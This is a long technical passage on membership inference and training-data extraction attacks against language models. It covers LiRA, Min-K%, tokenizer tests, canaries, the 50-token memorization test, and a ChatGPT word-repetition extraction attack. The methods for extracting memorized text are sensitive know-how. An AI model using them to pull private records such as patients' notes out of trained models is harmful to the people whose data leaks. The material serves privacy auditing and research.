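A single classifier for all records has a weakness. Some records are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them, and the classifier will tend to call them members. The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, avoids this by judging each record against its own history. Carlini and colleagues introduced it in the same paper that argued for reporting results at low false-positive rates. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record x in their training data and some without it, and notes the loss that each assigns to x. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to each group and computes how well each explains ℓ, the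 loss that the target model assigns to x:

Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x in the training data) / p(ℓ | x not in the training data)

A ratio above 1 favours membership. Suppose that for one radiology report, the losses from models trained on it have a mean of 2.0, the losses from models trained without it have a mean of 2.6, and the standard deviation is 0.3 in both groups. The target model assigns the report a loss of 2.0. Because the standard deviations are equal, the constants in the two normal densities cancel:

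Λ = exp[−(2.0 − 2.0)² / (2 × 0.3²)] / exp[−(2.0 − 2.6)² / (2 × 0.3²)] = 1 / e⁻² ≈ 7.4

The observed loss is about 7.4 times more likely if the report was a member than if it was not. To turn this into a probability, the attacker also needs the odds of membership before the test. In a city archive with one member for every 1,000 non-members, the odds after the test are 7.4 to 1,000, so the probability that this report was a member is about 0.7%. Although the test in this example has an AUC of 0.92, the loss would have to be about 1.26 or lower to reach even odds, and only about one member in 140 has a loss that low.

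### Scores that need no reference models

Training even one large language model is expensive, and LiRA can require hundreds. Most attacks on language models therefore use only the target model's token probabilities. The simplest attack treats a low loss as a sign of membership, but easy records can have a low loss even if they weren't in the training data. Two popular scores are designed to correct for this.

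The compression-ratio score divides the model's loss on a text by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard program. Repetitive text such as boilerplate compresses well, so a low loss on it is weaker evidence of membership than a low loss on text that zlib cannot shrink.

Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, often 20%. The idea is that a text the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities, and training on the text would have raised them. In the earlier example "No pleural effusion", the three token losses were 1.61, 2.30 and 0.11, so if K were 33, the score would depend only on the 2.30 for "pleural". A later variant, Min-K%++, compares each token's probability with those of all the other tokens the model could have chosen at that position.

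Many commercial services return only text. To infer membership from text alone, Hallinan and colleagues give the model the opening of a document, sample many continuations, and measure how many words of the real continuation fall within word sequences that also appear in the samples. On Wikipedia articles, the AUC was at most about 0.64 for the versions of GPT-3.5 they tested, and the newer GPT-4o was harder to attack. Their members and non-members came from different years, which they acknowledge may have affected the scores.

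### The strongest test on pretrained models

When scores that take little compute failed on pretrained models, it was unclear whether the scores were too weak or the models leaked little about membership. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) settled much of this question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA, a compute-intensive attack. They trained more than 4,000 models on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and ranged from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each experiment they fixed a pool of records and trained each model on its own random half, so every record was a member for some models and a non-member for others. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models, having found that 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

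In the main experiment each model went through its data once, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for spending computing power efficiently. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size:

| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues expected roughly equal results across model sizes and could not fully explain the jumps, though they suspect small differences between training runs caused them. When they instead trained all the models on the same amount of data, larger models were steadily more vulnerable. This suggests that the amount of text per parameter matters more than size alone. Developers now often train small models on thousands of tokens per parameter, so a single document in such a model's training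 data may be harder to detect than these figures imply.

For the 140-million-parameter model, the researchers examined the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members, from a pool in which half the records were members. Of these, 713 were members, so an attacker with 128 custom-built reference models would have been wrong about more than a quarter of the most confident guesses. The model did not reproduce the members that the attack identified. Even for the easiest of them, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating the text.

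Somewhat better attacks may exist. In *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, Tao and Shokri (2025) dispute how Hayes and colleagues implemented RMIA, a rival to LiRA. Tao and Shokri found RMIA stronger than LiRA with few reference models but report that the two perform about equally well with many, so the dispute mostly matters for attackers who can train only a few.

### What one document changes in a real training run

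*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested membership inference on OLMo 2 1B, a language model in public use. Its developer, the US-based Allen Institute for AI, publishes its models' training data and the exact order in which the models train on it. The researchers repeated the model's official middle stage of training, which covers 50 billion tokens, but replaced about 0.2% of the tokens with their own documents. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and how hard the model found them beforehand, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to include. They compared the resulting model with the institute's released model, whose training was identical except for the replacements.

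The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted into the training data once. Training on a document lowered its loss by an average of 0.0221, which amounts to making each token about 2% more probable. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document's loss fell more than its partner's. However, the effect was tiny compared with the variation between documents, so it seldom revealed whether an individual document had been trained on. The table shows how well different attackers could separate the inserted documents from their partners.

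| Score | What the attacker needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model's token probabilities | 0.519 |
| Compression ratio | The same | 0.517 |
| Min-K% | The same | 0.527 |
| Min-K%++ | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 0.559 |
| Loss compared with the model before this stage | An earlier published version | 0.603 |
| Loss compared with a retrained model | The full recipe and data, and the cost of a training run | 0.745 |
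| Loss compared with the same run minus the documents | A model no real attacker has | 0.767 |

The scores that use no reference are barely better than guessing. Banaei and colleagues conclude that these scores mainly measure how difficult a text is, since little of their advantage over guessing remained once the paired documents were equally difficult. Even with the perfect reference in the last row, the attack caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be false alarms. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the share of members caught to 8.8%.

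Detection rates vary widely between kinds of text. An attacker who knows a document's source and has comparable non-members can set a separate threshold for each source. With these thresholds, the perfect reference identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Dictated radiology reports are short and formulaic, so their detection rate may be closer to that of the Stack Exchange posts, though the study did not test medical text.

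### Repetition, forgetting and fine-tuning

Large-scale pretraining usually goes through most documents once, which weakens the evidence of membership. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a single pass gives each document little influence, and the variety of the surrounding text dilutes it further. The OLMo experiment shows that later training also overwrites the trace. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%.

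A comparison made only at the end of training would have missed this fading. Early documents left a larger initial trace because the training procedure took larger steps at the start, but that trace had longer to fade, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model. Hayes and colleagues found that later records were more exposed in their models. This is compatible with the result here, since Banaei and colleagues expect the balance to change with the schedule of step sizes. The fading slows once a developer turns the model into a chat assistant. After the full official procedure, 89% of the remaining average effect was still there.

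Repetition, by contrast, makes membership easier to detect. In the OLMo run, the average drop in loss grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack caught 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough because each rests on only about 100 pairs, but the increase is far too large to be chance. Hayes and colleagues saw the same pattern when they kept total training constant. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

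Fine-tuning combines several conditions that make membership inference easier. The dataset is small, the developer often trains on it several times, and little or no later training overwrites what the model learned from it. If the developer started from a public model, the attacker can also use that model as a good reference. For example, if a hospital fine-tunes MedGemma on its own notes, anyone who can query the resulting model can download the original and compare the two.

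In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what this comparison measures. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model for three passes over 10,000 educational texts. The loss per token fell by an average of 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members from the same source. Most of the improvement came from learning the subject and its vocabulary. The biggest drops occurred on common technical terms and dominated the average, but they did not help distinguish members from non-members.

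Their attack therefore slides short windows along the text instead of averaging, and records which of the two models has the lower loss in each window. The score is the share of windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss, so one extreme token can affect only the few windows that contain it. Across eleven datasets, the mean AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier attacks, and the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 5.2% to 14.6%. The attack needs the loss of every token, which anyone with the weights can compute and some standard serving software returns on request.

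An attacker who sees only a model's text output can test it with questions about a record. In *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), Chen, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each record and counted the target model's correct answers. The AUC averaged 0.873 on six fine-tuned models and 0.815 on synthetic medical records. The attack classifies a record as a member if the model answers at least two questions correctly. With four options per question, random guessing would meet that threshold 26% of the time. A model might also have learned the answers from another document, so correct answers are better evidence that it can supply the facts than that it trained on a particular record.

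### Whole datasets and tokenizers

A publisher or a hospital often wants to know about a whole collection, which is a much easier question. In the OLMo run, the average advantage of an inserted document over its partner was 0.0221, and the standard deviation of that advantage was 0.0309. The ratio of the two is about 0.71. Averaging over n pairs shrinks the random variation by the square root of n, so the average stands 0.71 × √n standard errors above zero. A test with a 5% false-positive rate that succeeds 80% of the time requires about 2.49 standard errors:

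n ≈ (2.49 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

In practice, 13 pairs were enough. An attacker with a retrained reference model needed 14, and one with only the earlier published version needed 87. The AUC for distinguishing groups of members from groups of non-members rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20.

These numbers depend on having non-members from the same source. The inserted papers improved the model's predictions for scientific papers in general, so papers it had never trained on gained 0.0421, more than the 0.0232 that membership itself added. A publisher that compared its articles with unrelated text would measure both effects together, and collecting more articles would not separate them. The publisher might show only that the developer had trained on something similar.

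The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, offers another way to test whether a dataset was used in training. A developer builds the tokenizer's vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, so a string that is common in one dataset and rare elsewhere can become its own token. For example, OpenAI's vocabulary contains "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) bases a membership test on such tokens. Major developers publish their tokenizers so that customers can check their bills, and an attacker with ordinary resources can train comparable ones.

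The attack applies the shadow-model idea to tokenizer vocabularies. The attacker trains many tokenizers on random samples of web data, some including the dataset in question and some not, and finds the tokens that tend to appear only when the dataset is included. If many of these are in the published vocabulary, the dataset was probably in the tokenizer's training data. The attack achieved an AUC of 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. A version that needs less computation, which trains one tokenizer and estimates how frequent a string had to be to enter the vocabulary, reached 0.740. Larger datasets were easier to detect, as were datasets behind larger vocabularies, which developers have been moving toward. Leaving rare tokens out of the vocabulary helps somewhat, but it makes the tokenizer less efficient and does not hide large datasets.

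A positive result from a tokenizer test shows that a dataset helped to build the vocabulary, but doesn't prove that the model trained on it. Developers sometimes reuse tokenizers, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, so the model may have trained on other data. The test also cannot detect a single patient's record unless that record repeats an unusual string often enough to influence the merges.

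### Blind baselines

Many papers report much higher scores for pretrained models than these experiments suggest, usually because of how researchers collect non-members. Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model trained on, but they know roughly when its developer stopped collecting data. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, therefore takes Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The labels are mostly right, but a reader could sort many of the articles without a language model, because only the later ones mention events from 2023.

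Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a simple classifier to sort WikiMIA articles into members and non-members by the words in them, without using the language model under attack. The classifier identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, far better than the best attack that came with the benchmark. A classifier of this kind is called a blind baseline. When it succeeds, a high attack score on the same data is no evidence that the model leaks anything.

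Researchers still publish such scores. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal attention patterns of open models and reports an AUC of 0.996 on a version of WikiMIA. Attention patterns may well contain information about membership, but they also reflect which words are in the text, so a classifier trained on them can learn to recognize the articles' dates. Other test sets have different flaws. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models on true questions and answers, and builds non-members from events after the model's original training or from false answers. A model may react differently to "The capital of France is Lyon" simply because the statement is false.

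Even careful removal of duplicates can leave clues about which documents were used for training. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a rare document. If both land in the training half, a developer who removes duplicates there keeps one. If both land in the held-out half, a researcher who removes only documents that match the training data keeps both. The two halves therefore differ slightly, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which a blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some parts of a benchmark built this way.

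One proposal is a cleaner method that works for any model whose developer has published the training order and intermediate versions. Because the developer shuffled the data, the data used before a given point in training is statistically the same as the data used after it. Researchers can take a version of the model saved at that point and use the earlier data as members and the later data as non-members. Four blind classifiers did no better than chance on this split. Six published attacks, including loss, compression ratio and Min-K%, also did no better than chance on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Forgetting may partly explain the attacks' failure, because most of the members were used in training long before the version was saved.

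Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *OLMo-Detect*. They tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using members and non-members with similar dates, quality and vocabulary. Blind classifiers scored an AUC of 0.50, equivalent to guessing, while the best attacks, including the simple compression-ratio score, averaged 0.68. Curated maths problems were by far the easiest to detect and raised the average for the middle stage of training. Unlike Banaei and colleagues, they did not match documents on how difficult they were for the model before training, so some of the 0.68 may reflect difficulty that a word-counting classifier cannot measure. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, more than the 0.18 gap between guessing and their best average.

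### Why nobody can certify a false-positive rate

Better benchmarks show how an attack performs on the models that researchers tested. Someone who accuses a particular company needs to know how often the test would accuse it wrongly. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish this for a commercial model. The false-positive rate in such a case is

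FPR = Pr[the test says "member" | the developer trained the model without x]

where the probability is over all the models that the developer might have produced without x. To estimate it, the accuser would have to train such models, which requires the company's data, its methods and a great deal of money. If the accuser knew exactly what was in the data, there would be no need for the test.

To estimate how often a membership test would wrongly identify a document x as a member, researchers usually run the test on other documents known to be non-members and count the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this estimate fails completely. Suppose that models trained without x assign it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance events in training, and always assign a loss of 1 to every other non-member. A test that classifies any document with a loss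 below 0.5 as a member is then wrong about x half the time, but its estimated error rate is zero no matter how many other non-members are checked.

The case is artificial, and real losses rarely cause problems this severe. But the concern is realistic, because the LiRA results show that the right threshold differs from record to record and that finding it requires models trained without the record. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) shows a related problem in practice, which is that attacks frequently flag non-members as members when they closely resemble one. An accused company's lawyers could collect such non-members and show a jury how often the test gets them wrong.

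To get a better comparison, some accusers compare documents from just before the developer's cutoff date with documents from just after it, when topics and style have hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues object that this works only for the last few weeks of data, that the official cutoff may be inaccurate, and that the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of the supposed members would be in the training data.

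Another approach compares a model's loss on a published newspaper article with its loss on unpublished drafts. A lower loss on the published version seems to show that the developer trained on it, but the comparison has two problems. Final versions differ systematically from drafts, and publication leads other web pages to repeat details of the final version. To illustrate the second problem, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, but on none of the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the text of the book. Comparing the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the novels.

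### Random markers

The drafts fail because the published version differs from them in ways that affect the model. Using meaningless random markers, called canaries, avoids this problem. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of its web pages, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't notice it. Later, the newspaper computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the published string is among the 10 with the lowest loss, the newspaper concludes that the developer trained on its pages.

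The false-positive rate of this test has a simple limit. If the developer did not train on the marker, the model has no connection with the lottery, and each of the 1,000 strings was equally likely to be the published one. However oddly the model treats some of them, only 10 can be in the first 10 places. So the chance that the published string is among them is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, with a set X of possible strings and a rule that accepts the first k places:

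FPR ≤ k / |X|

The proof doesn't require anyone to retrain the model or know what else was in its data. However, the newspaper must have picked at random and be able to show that it did, for example by depositing the list and the method of the draw with a third party beforehand. The marker must also not influence what other people publish.

The guarantee covers only false accusations, so the test can still miss a developer who used the pages. A developer who strips hidden code from web pages will remove the marker, and one who trains on the pages only once may leave too faint a trace for the marker to rank highly. Putting the same marker on many pages should help, because repetition strongly increased detection in the OLMo run, although removing duplicates may undo that. A positive result proves only that the developer trained on text containing the marker, not which of the newspaper's articles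 that text included.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof that a model was trained on a text. The first is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the owner works into the wording, for instance by favouring words from a secret random list. A model trained on enough watermarked text reproduces the pattern, and they cite work that detected it when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The second is extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model produce several sentences of an unusual text word for word, so that coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

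### What attackers, auditors and courts can rely on

An attacker does not have to convince anyone else and may be content with a probability. For a single document in a large pretrained model, that probability will usually be too low to act on. Three things raise it: repeated or fine-tuning data, a good reference model and a short list of candidates. The list of candidates matters as much as the attack itself. At a 1% false-positive rate, Banaei and colleagues calculate that only 17% of the documents flagged by their plain comparison would be members if 5% of the candidates were, but 79% would be if half were. An insurer with reason to suspect that an applicant attended the HIV clinic is in the second position, but if it tested every applicant, the share of correct flags would fall below 17%.

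A developer auditing its own model does not face the accuser's difficulties. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes this setting, in which the model's owner takes both roles in the membership inference game before releasing the model. A hospital can hold out a random sample of notes from fine-tuning, then measure how often a test wrongly flags them as training data. This false-positive rate is valid because the hospital controlled the random selection. The hospital can also insert random markers, repeat them different numbers of times, and see how many repetitions make them detectable.

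An audit that finds little leakage is harder to trust than one that finds a lot, because a stronger attack might find more. On the same OLMo documents, loss alone gave an AUC of 0.519 and a comparison with the right reference gave 0.767, so an auditor who tried only loss would have concluded that there was nothing to find. An audit shows that leakage is at least as bad as the best attack tried, whereas differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve. Auditors should also check which words account for a high score. When Tao and Shokri broke scores down by token, they found that the leakage in the two highest-scoring texts was mostly of ordinary words, not the invented passport numbers and email addresses.

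In court, an ordinary membership score can support other evidence, such as crawl logs or testimony about where a dataset came from, but it should not come with a stated error rate. According to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, language and privacy researcher Ivan Habernal said in an October 2026 talk that membership inference can provide evidence that a book was in the training data but not definitive proof, especially when researchers know little about that data. A court can find out more directly if it can order the developer to disclose its training data.

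Random markers and watermarks can support a membership test with a stated error rate, but only if the owner added them before the developer collected the text. They do not help an author whose books were already online. If the developer's records are unavailable, that author has to rely on extraction, which works only when the model has memorized the text well enough to reproduce it.

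## Memorization and the extraction of training data

A model has memorized a training record if its weights encode more of that record than the model could predict from other text. Researchers usually infer memorization from the output because they can't read it directly from the weights. Extraction means deliberately getting a model to reproduce a memorized record. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, stress that memorization is a property of the trained model, while the output also depends on how the software chooses tokens and on any filters around the model. A model may therefore have memorized a text that never appears in the output its customers see.

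A model can also output memorized text when nobody is trying to extract it, which is called accidental regurgitation. In the first section's example, a clinician accepted an automatic completion that contained another patient's name. The clinician's request was ordinary, so a service that monitors for suspicious prompts would not have caught the leak.

### The first extractions

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reported the first extractions of training data from a large language model. The team recovered hundreds of passages word for word, including rare and sensitive ones, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It was harder to tell memorized passages from text that any model predicts easily, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated many times. The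 2021 team kept only passages with an unexpectedly high probability under the model, compared with a smaller model or with the zlib compression described in the previous section.

A 2023 follow-up, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that models are more likely to reproduce text that appears more often in the data. Each repetition can further raise the probability the model assigns to that exact sequence of words, and a larger model can store more details that do not help it predict other text. Developers therefore often remove duplicates before training.

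Also in 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues carried out the first large-scale extraction from a commercial system. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. Chat assistants seldom continue a passage the way a plain language model does, so they can appear to have memorized little. The attack showed that training a model to behave as an assistant can hide memorized text without removing it.

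### The 50-token test

The usual way to measure memorization starts from text that is known to be in the training data:

1. The researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document.
2. The model receives the first 50, called the prefix.
3. The model generates 50 more by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.
4. The test counts a success only if all 50 match the document.

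Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that matches shorter than fifty tokens (about 37 English words) are often coincidences, because a fluent model will produce common phrases anyway. The prompt must also not supply the text it is meant to extract. A chatbot that is given the first line of a Harry Potter novel and asked to repeat it will do so whether or not it has memorized the book.

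Greedy decoding produces one continuation, which either matches the training text or does not. Most software instead samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts. Probabilistic extraction therefore computes the chance of getting the exact continuation by multiplying its token probabilities, as in the first section. For a 50-token continuation, the result equals e^(−50 × loss). Anyone with the weights can compute it in a single pass, without generating any text. Researchers usually assume that the software samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

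*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, assigned the novel's exact wording a probability of 0.1431 and a close variant a slightly higher one, 0.1477. The standard test would record a failure, although the model would produce the exact passage about once in every seven attempts. Another close variant had a probability of 0.0671, so the chance of getting the exact passage or a close variant was at least 0.3579.

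A near-verbatim test counts all such variants, for example those within five token edits of the original. Adding up their probabilities one by one is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens out of 50. The researchers instead search for the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance of extraction and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the share of passages with at least a 0.1% chance of extraction rose from 1.42% for exact matches to 2.57% for near ones. Whether a near match discloses sensitive information depends on the data, since a radiology report with a misplaced comma still reveals the diagnosis, but a telephone number with one wrong digit doesn't reveal the original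 number.

### Matched controls

Even a long match is evidence of memorization only if the model would be unlikely to produce comparable text that it did not train on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a statistical test in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They took 5,000 passages in OLMo 2's training data from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and scored how readily it produced the next 10 or 50 tokens.

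The controls set the threshold. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a passage counts as memorized only if it scores above the fifth-highest of the 5,000 controls. By the same ranking argument as for random markers, a non-member from the same source has a chance of at most 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%, of landing in the top five. In general, with N controls and a threshold at the Kth-highest score:

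FPR ≤ K / (N + 1)

This is a conformal test, which relies on rankings and needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Certifying a low rate takes many controls, so a hospital with 200 held-out notes could not certify a rate below 1/201, or about 0.5%.

With greedy decoding, every score is either 0 or 1, so there is no threshold to adjust. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model were:

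| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive level set by the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

A study that tested only training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization, but the same procedure finds about a quarter of that rate in articles the model never trained on. At 50 tokens this problem nearly disappears, since the model reproduced only one control (0.02%), and even that one contained text from before the cutoff. The certified level is higher than 0.02% only because the formula also counts the candidate.

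Longer continuations are harder for a model to reproduce, but they give stronger evidence of memorization. Memorization can be scored by the probability a model assigns to a continuation. To hold false positives to 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needs a probability above 0.95, because a model can predict many ordinary phrases with near certainty. A 50-token continuation needs only 0.0000089. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

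Memorization still increased with model size in this comparison. In a version of the experiment that sampled from the full vocabulary, the memorized share at a target false-positive rate of 1% was 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.08% for the 13-billion model and 11.38% for the 32-billion model. At a target rate of 0.1%, the share was about 3.7% for both of the larger models.

The weak point is that the controls are newer than the training passages, the same design that made the WikiMIA benchmark unreliable. If articles from 2024 are harder to predict, the threshold will be too low, and some merely predictable text will count as memorized. The researchers acknowledge that matching is a best effort. A difference in dates could easily shift an average loss, but it is a poor explanation for an exact match of 37 consecutive words.

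Controls that contain old text cause the opposite error, making the measured share too low. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained old text, and removing them raised the share at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. A post-cutoff date therefore doesn't establish that a passage is new to the model.

### Five-word matches

A dispute over copyrighted books shows why the controls matter. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that three large models, after fine-tuning on other books, could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The researchers gave each model a detailed summary of an excerpt, generated 100 versions, and counted a word in the book as reproduced if it fell within any run of five matching words.

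Cooper, who has helped develop rival measures, wrote a rebuttal after prospective plaintiffs asked about the paper. The summaries supplied names, events and their order, so a capable model could reassemble short phrases from the prompt. In 24 of the 243 results, a model scored 20–51% for a book although no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories as a comparison, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a score they described as close to zero.

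The researchers could have shown how much of the coverage was false by running the procedure on books published after the models' training, but they did not. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are real extraction. The models have therefore memorized parts of these books, but a court cannot tell from the percentages how much they memorized.

### Memorized books and query budgets

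For a single book, there is no population to sample randomly. Cooper and colleagues instead compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with public weights, with later books by the same authors. They first removed quotations of older works from the newer books, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then scored every overlapping 50-token passage and set each threshold just above the highest score in the newer book.

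| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Share of the book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Practically none |

These thresholds are very small because each applies to a product of 50 probabilities. A threshold of 10⁻²¹ means the model gives each of the author's actual next tokens a typical probability of about 38%. No passage of the newer Dan Brown novel exceeded this threshold once quotations were removed. Unlike the Wikipedia test, this one has no certified error rate, because it relies on a single control book. The result does not depend heavily on the exact threshold. Raising it 100,000-fold still leaves 55.6%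 of *The Da Vinci Code*.

Most of that text is out of reach for someone who can only sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of extracting a passage, the chance of extracting it at least once is 9.5% after a hundred attempts and 63% after a thousand. Reaching a 95% chance takes 2,995 attempts, or about 3/p in general. The *Gatsby* passage would take 20 attempts to reach that chance. A passage at the 10⁻²¹ threshold would take 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would last nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

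Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text extractably memorized only if it passes the matched comparison and an attacker could generate it in a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted word for word and 18.7% nearly word for word, compared with the 68.5% that the model has memorized. For both extraction figures, the attacker supplies the 50 tokens before each passage, and so must already have much of the book. But Llama 3.1 70B can generate almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from one short opening, because each correct passage serves as the prompt for the next.

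In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly the whole text of a few books from commercial models, though most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less.

### Chance and unseen text

Such matches between a model's output and its training data are far too unlikely to be luck, even though a model that picks words at random could in principle produce any text. Choosing uniformly at random among 40 tokens at each step would produce a given 50-token passage with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰.

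The control books provide a fairer comparison, with a fluent model writing in the same author's style. A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model generates within 100,000 attempts has a probability of at least 0.00003, more than 10¹⁶ times that of the most probable control passage. The objection does hold when someone generates huge amounts of text and searches it for short matches, because some will occur by coincidence.

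Two 2025 papers, *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues) and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues), raise a more serious objection. If models can complete passages absent from their training data, a successful completion would not prove that the model was trained on the passage.

An earlier method searched for an artificial prompt that made a model produce a chosen sentence, and counted the sentence as memorized if the prompt was shorter. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a slightly relaxed criterion. The method counted a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorized, using a 14-token prompt to produce 17 tokens. It also counted a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained, using a 22-token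 prompt to produce 23 tokens. The second prompt contained several words from the remark.

This is a reason to run every procedure on controls, meaning text the model has not seen. If a procedure succeeds equally often on that text, its success is not evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues reply that neither of the two papers removed near-duplicates of training data from its supposedly unseen text. A model trained on many slightly different copies of the US Constitution has memorized its text, even if one exact version was missing from the training data.

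The reply works if the question is whether the model has stored the content, but not if it is whether the developer used a particular file, since the model may have learned the same words from another copy. For a hospital, this means that deleting a patient's discharge letter from the training set may achieve little if the family doctor's records quote most of it.

### Diffusion models for text and images

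Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order and often more than one at a time. The number of steps affects how much training data it leaks. Suppose a form has blanks for a first name and a surname, and the model assigns equal probability to Anna Weber, the real patient, and Omar Khan. If it fills both blanks at once, it chooses each name independently and produces "Anna Weber" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it fills in the first name and then the surname, the probability is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because the surname is chosen to match the first name.

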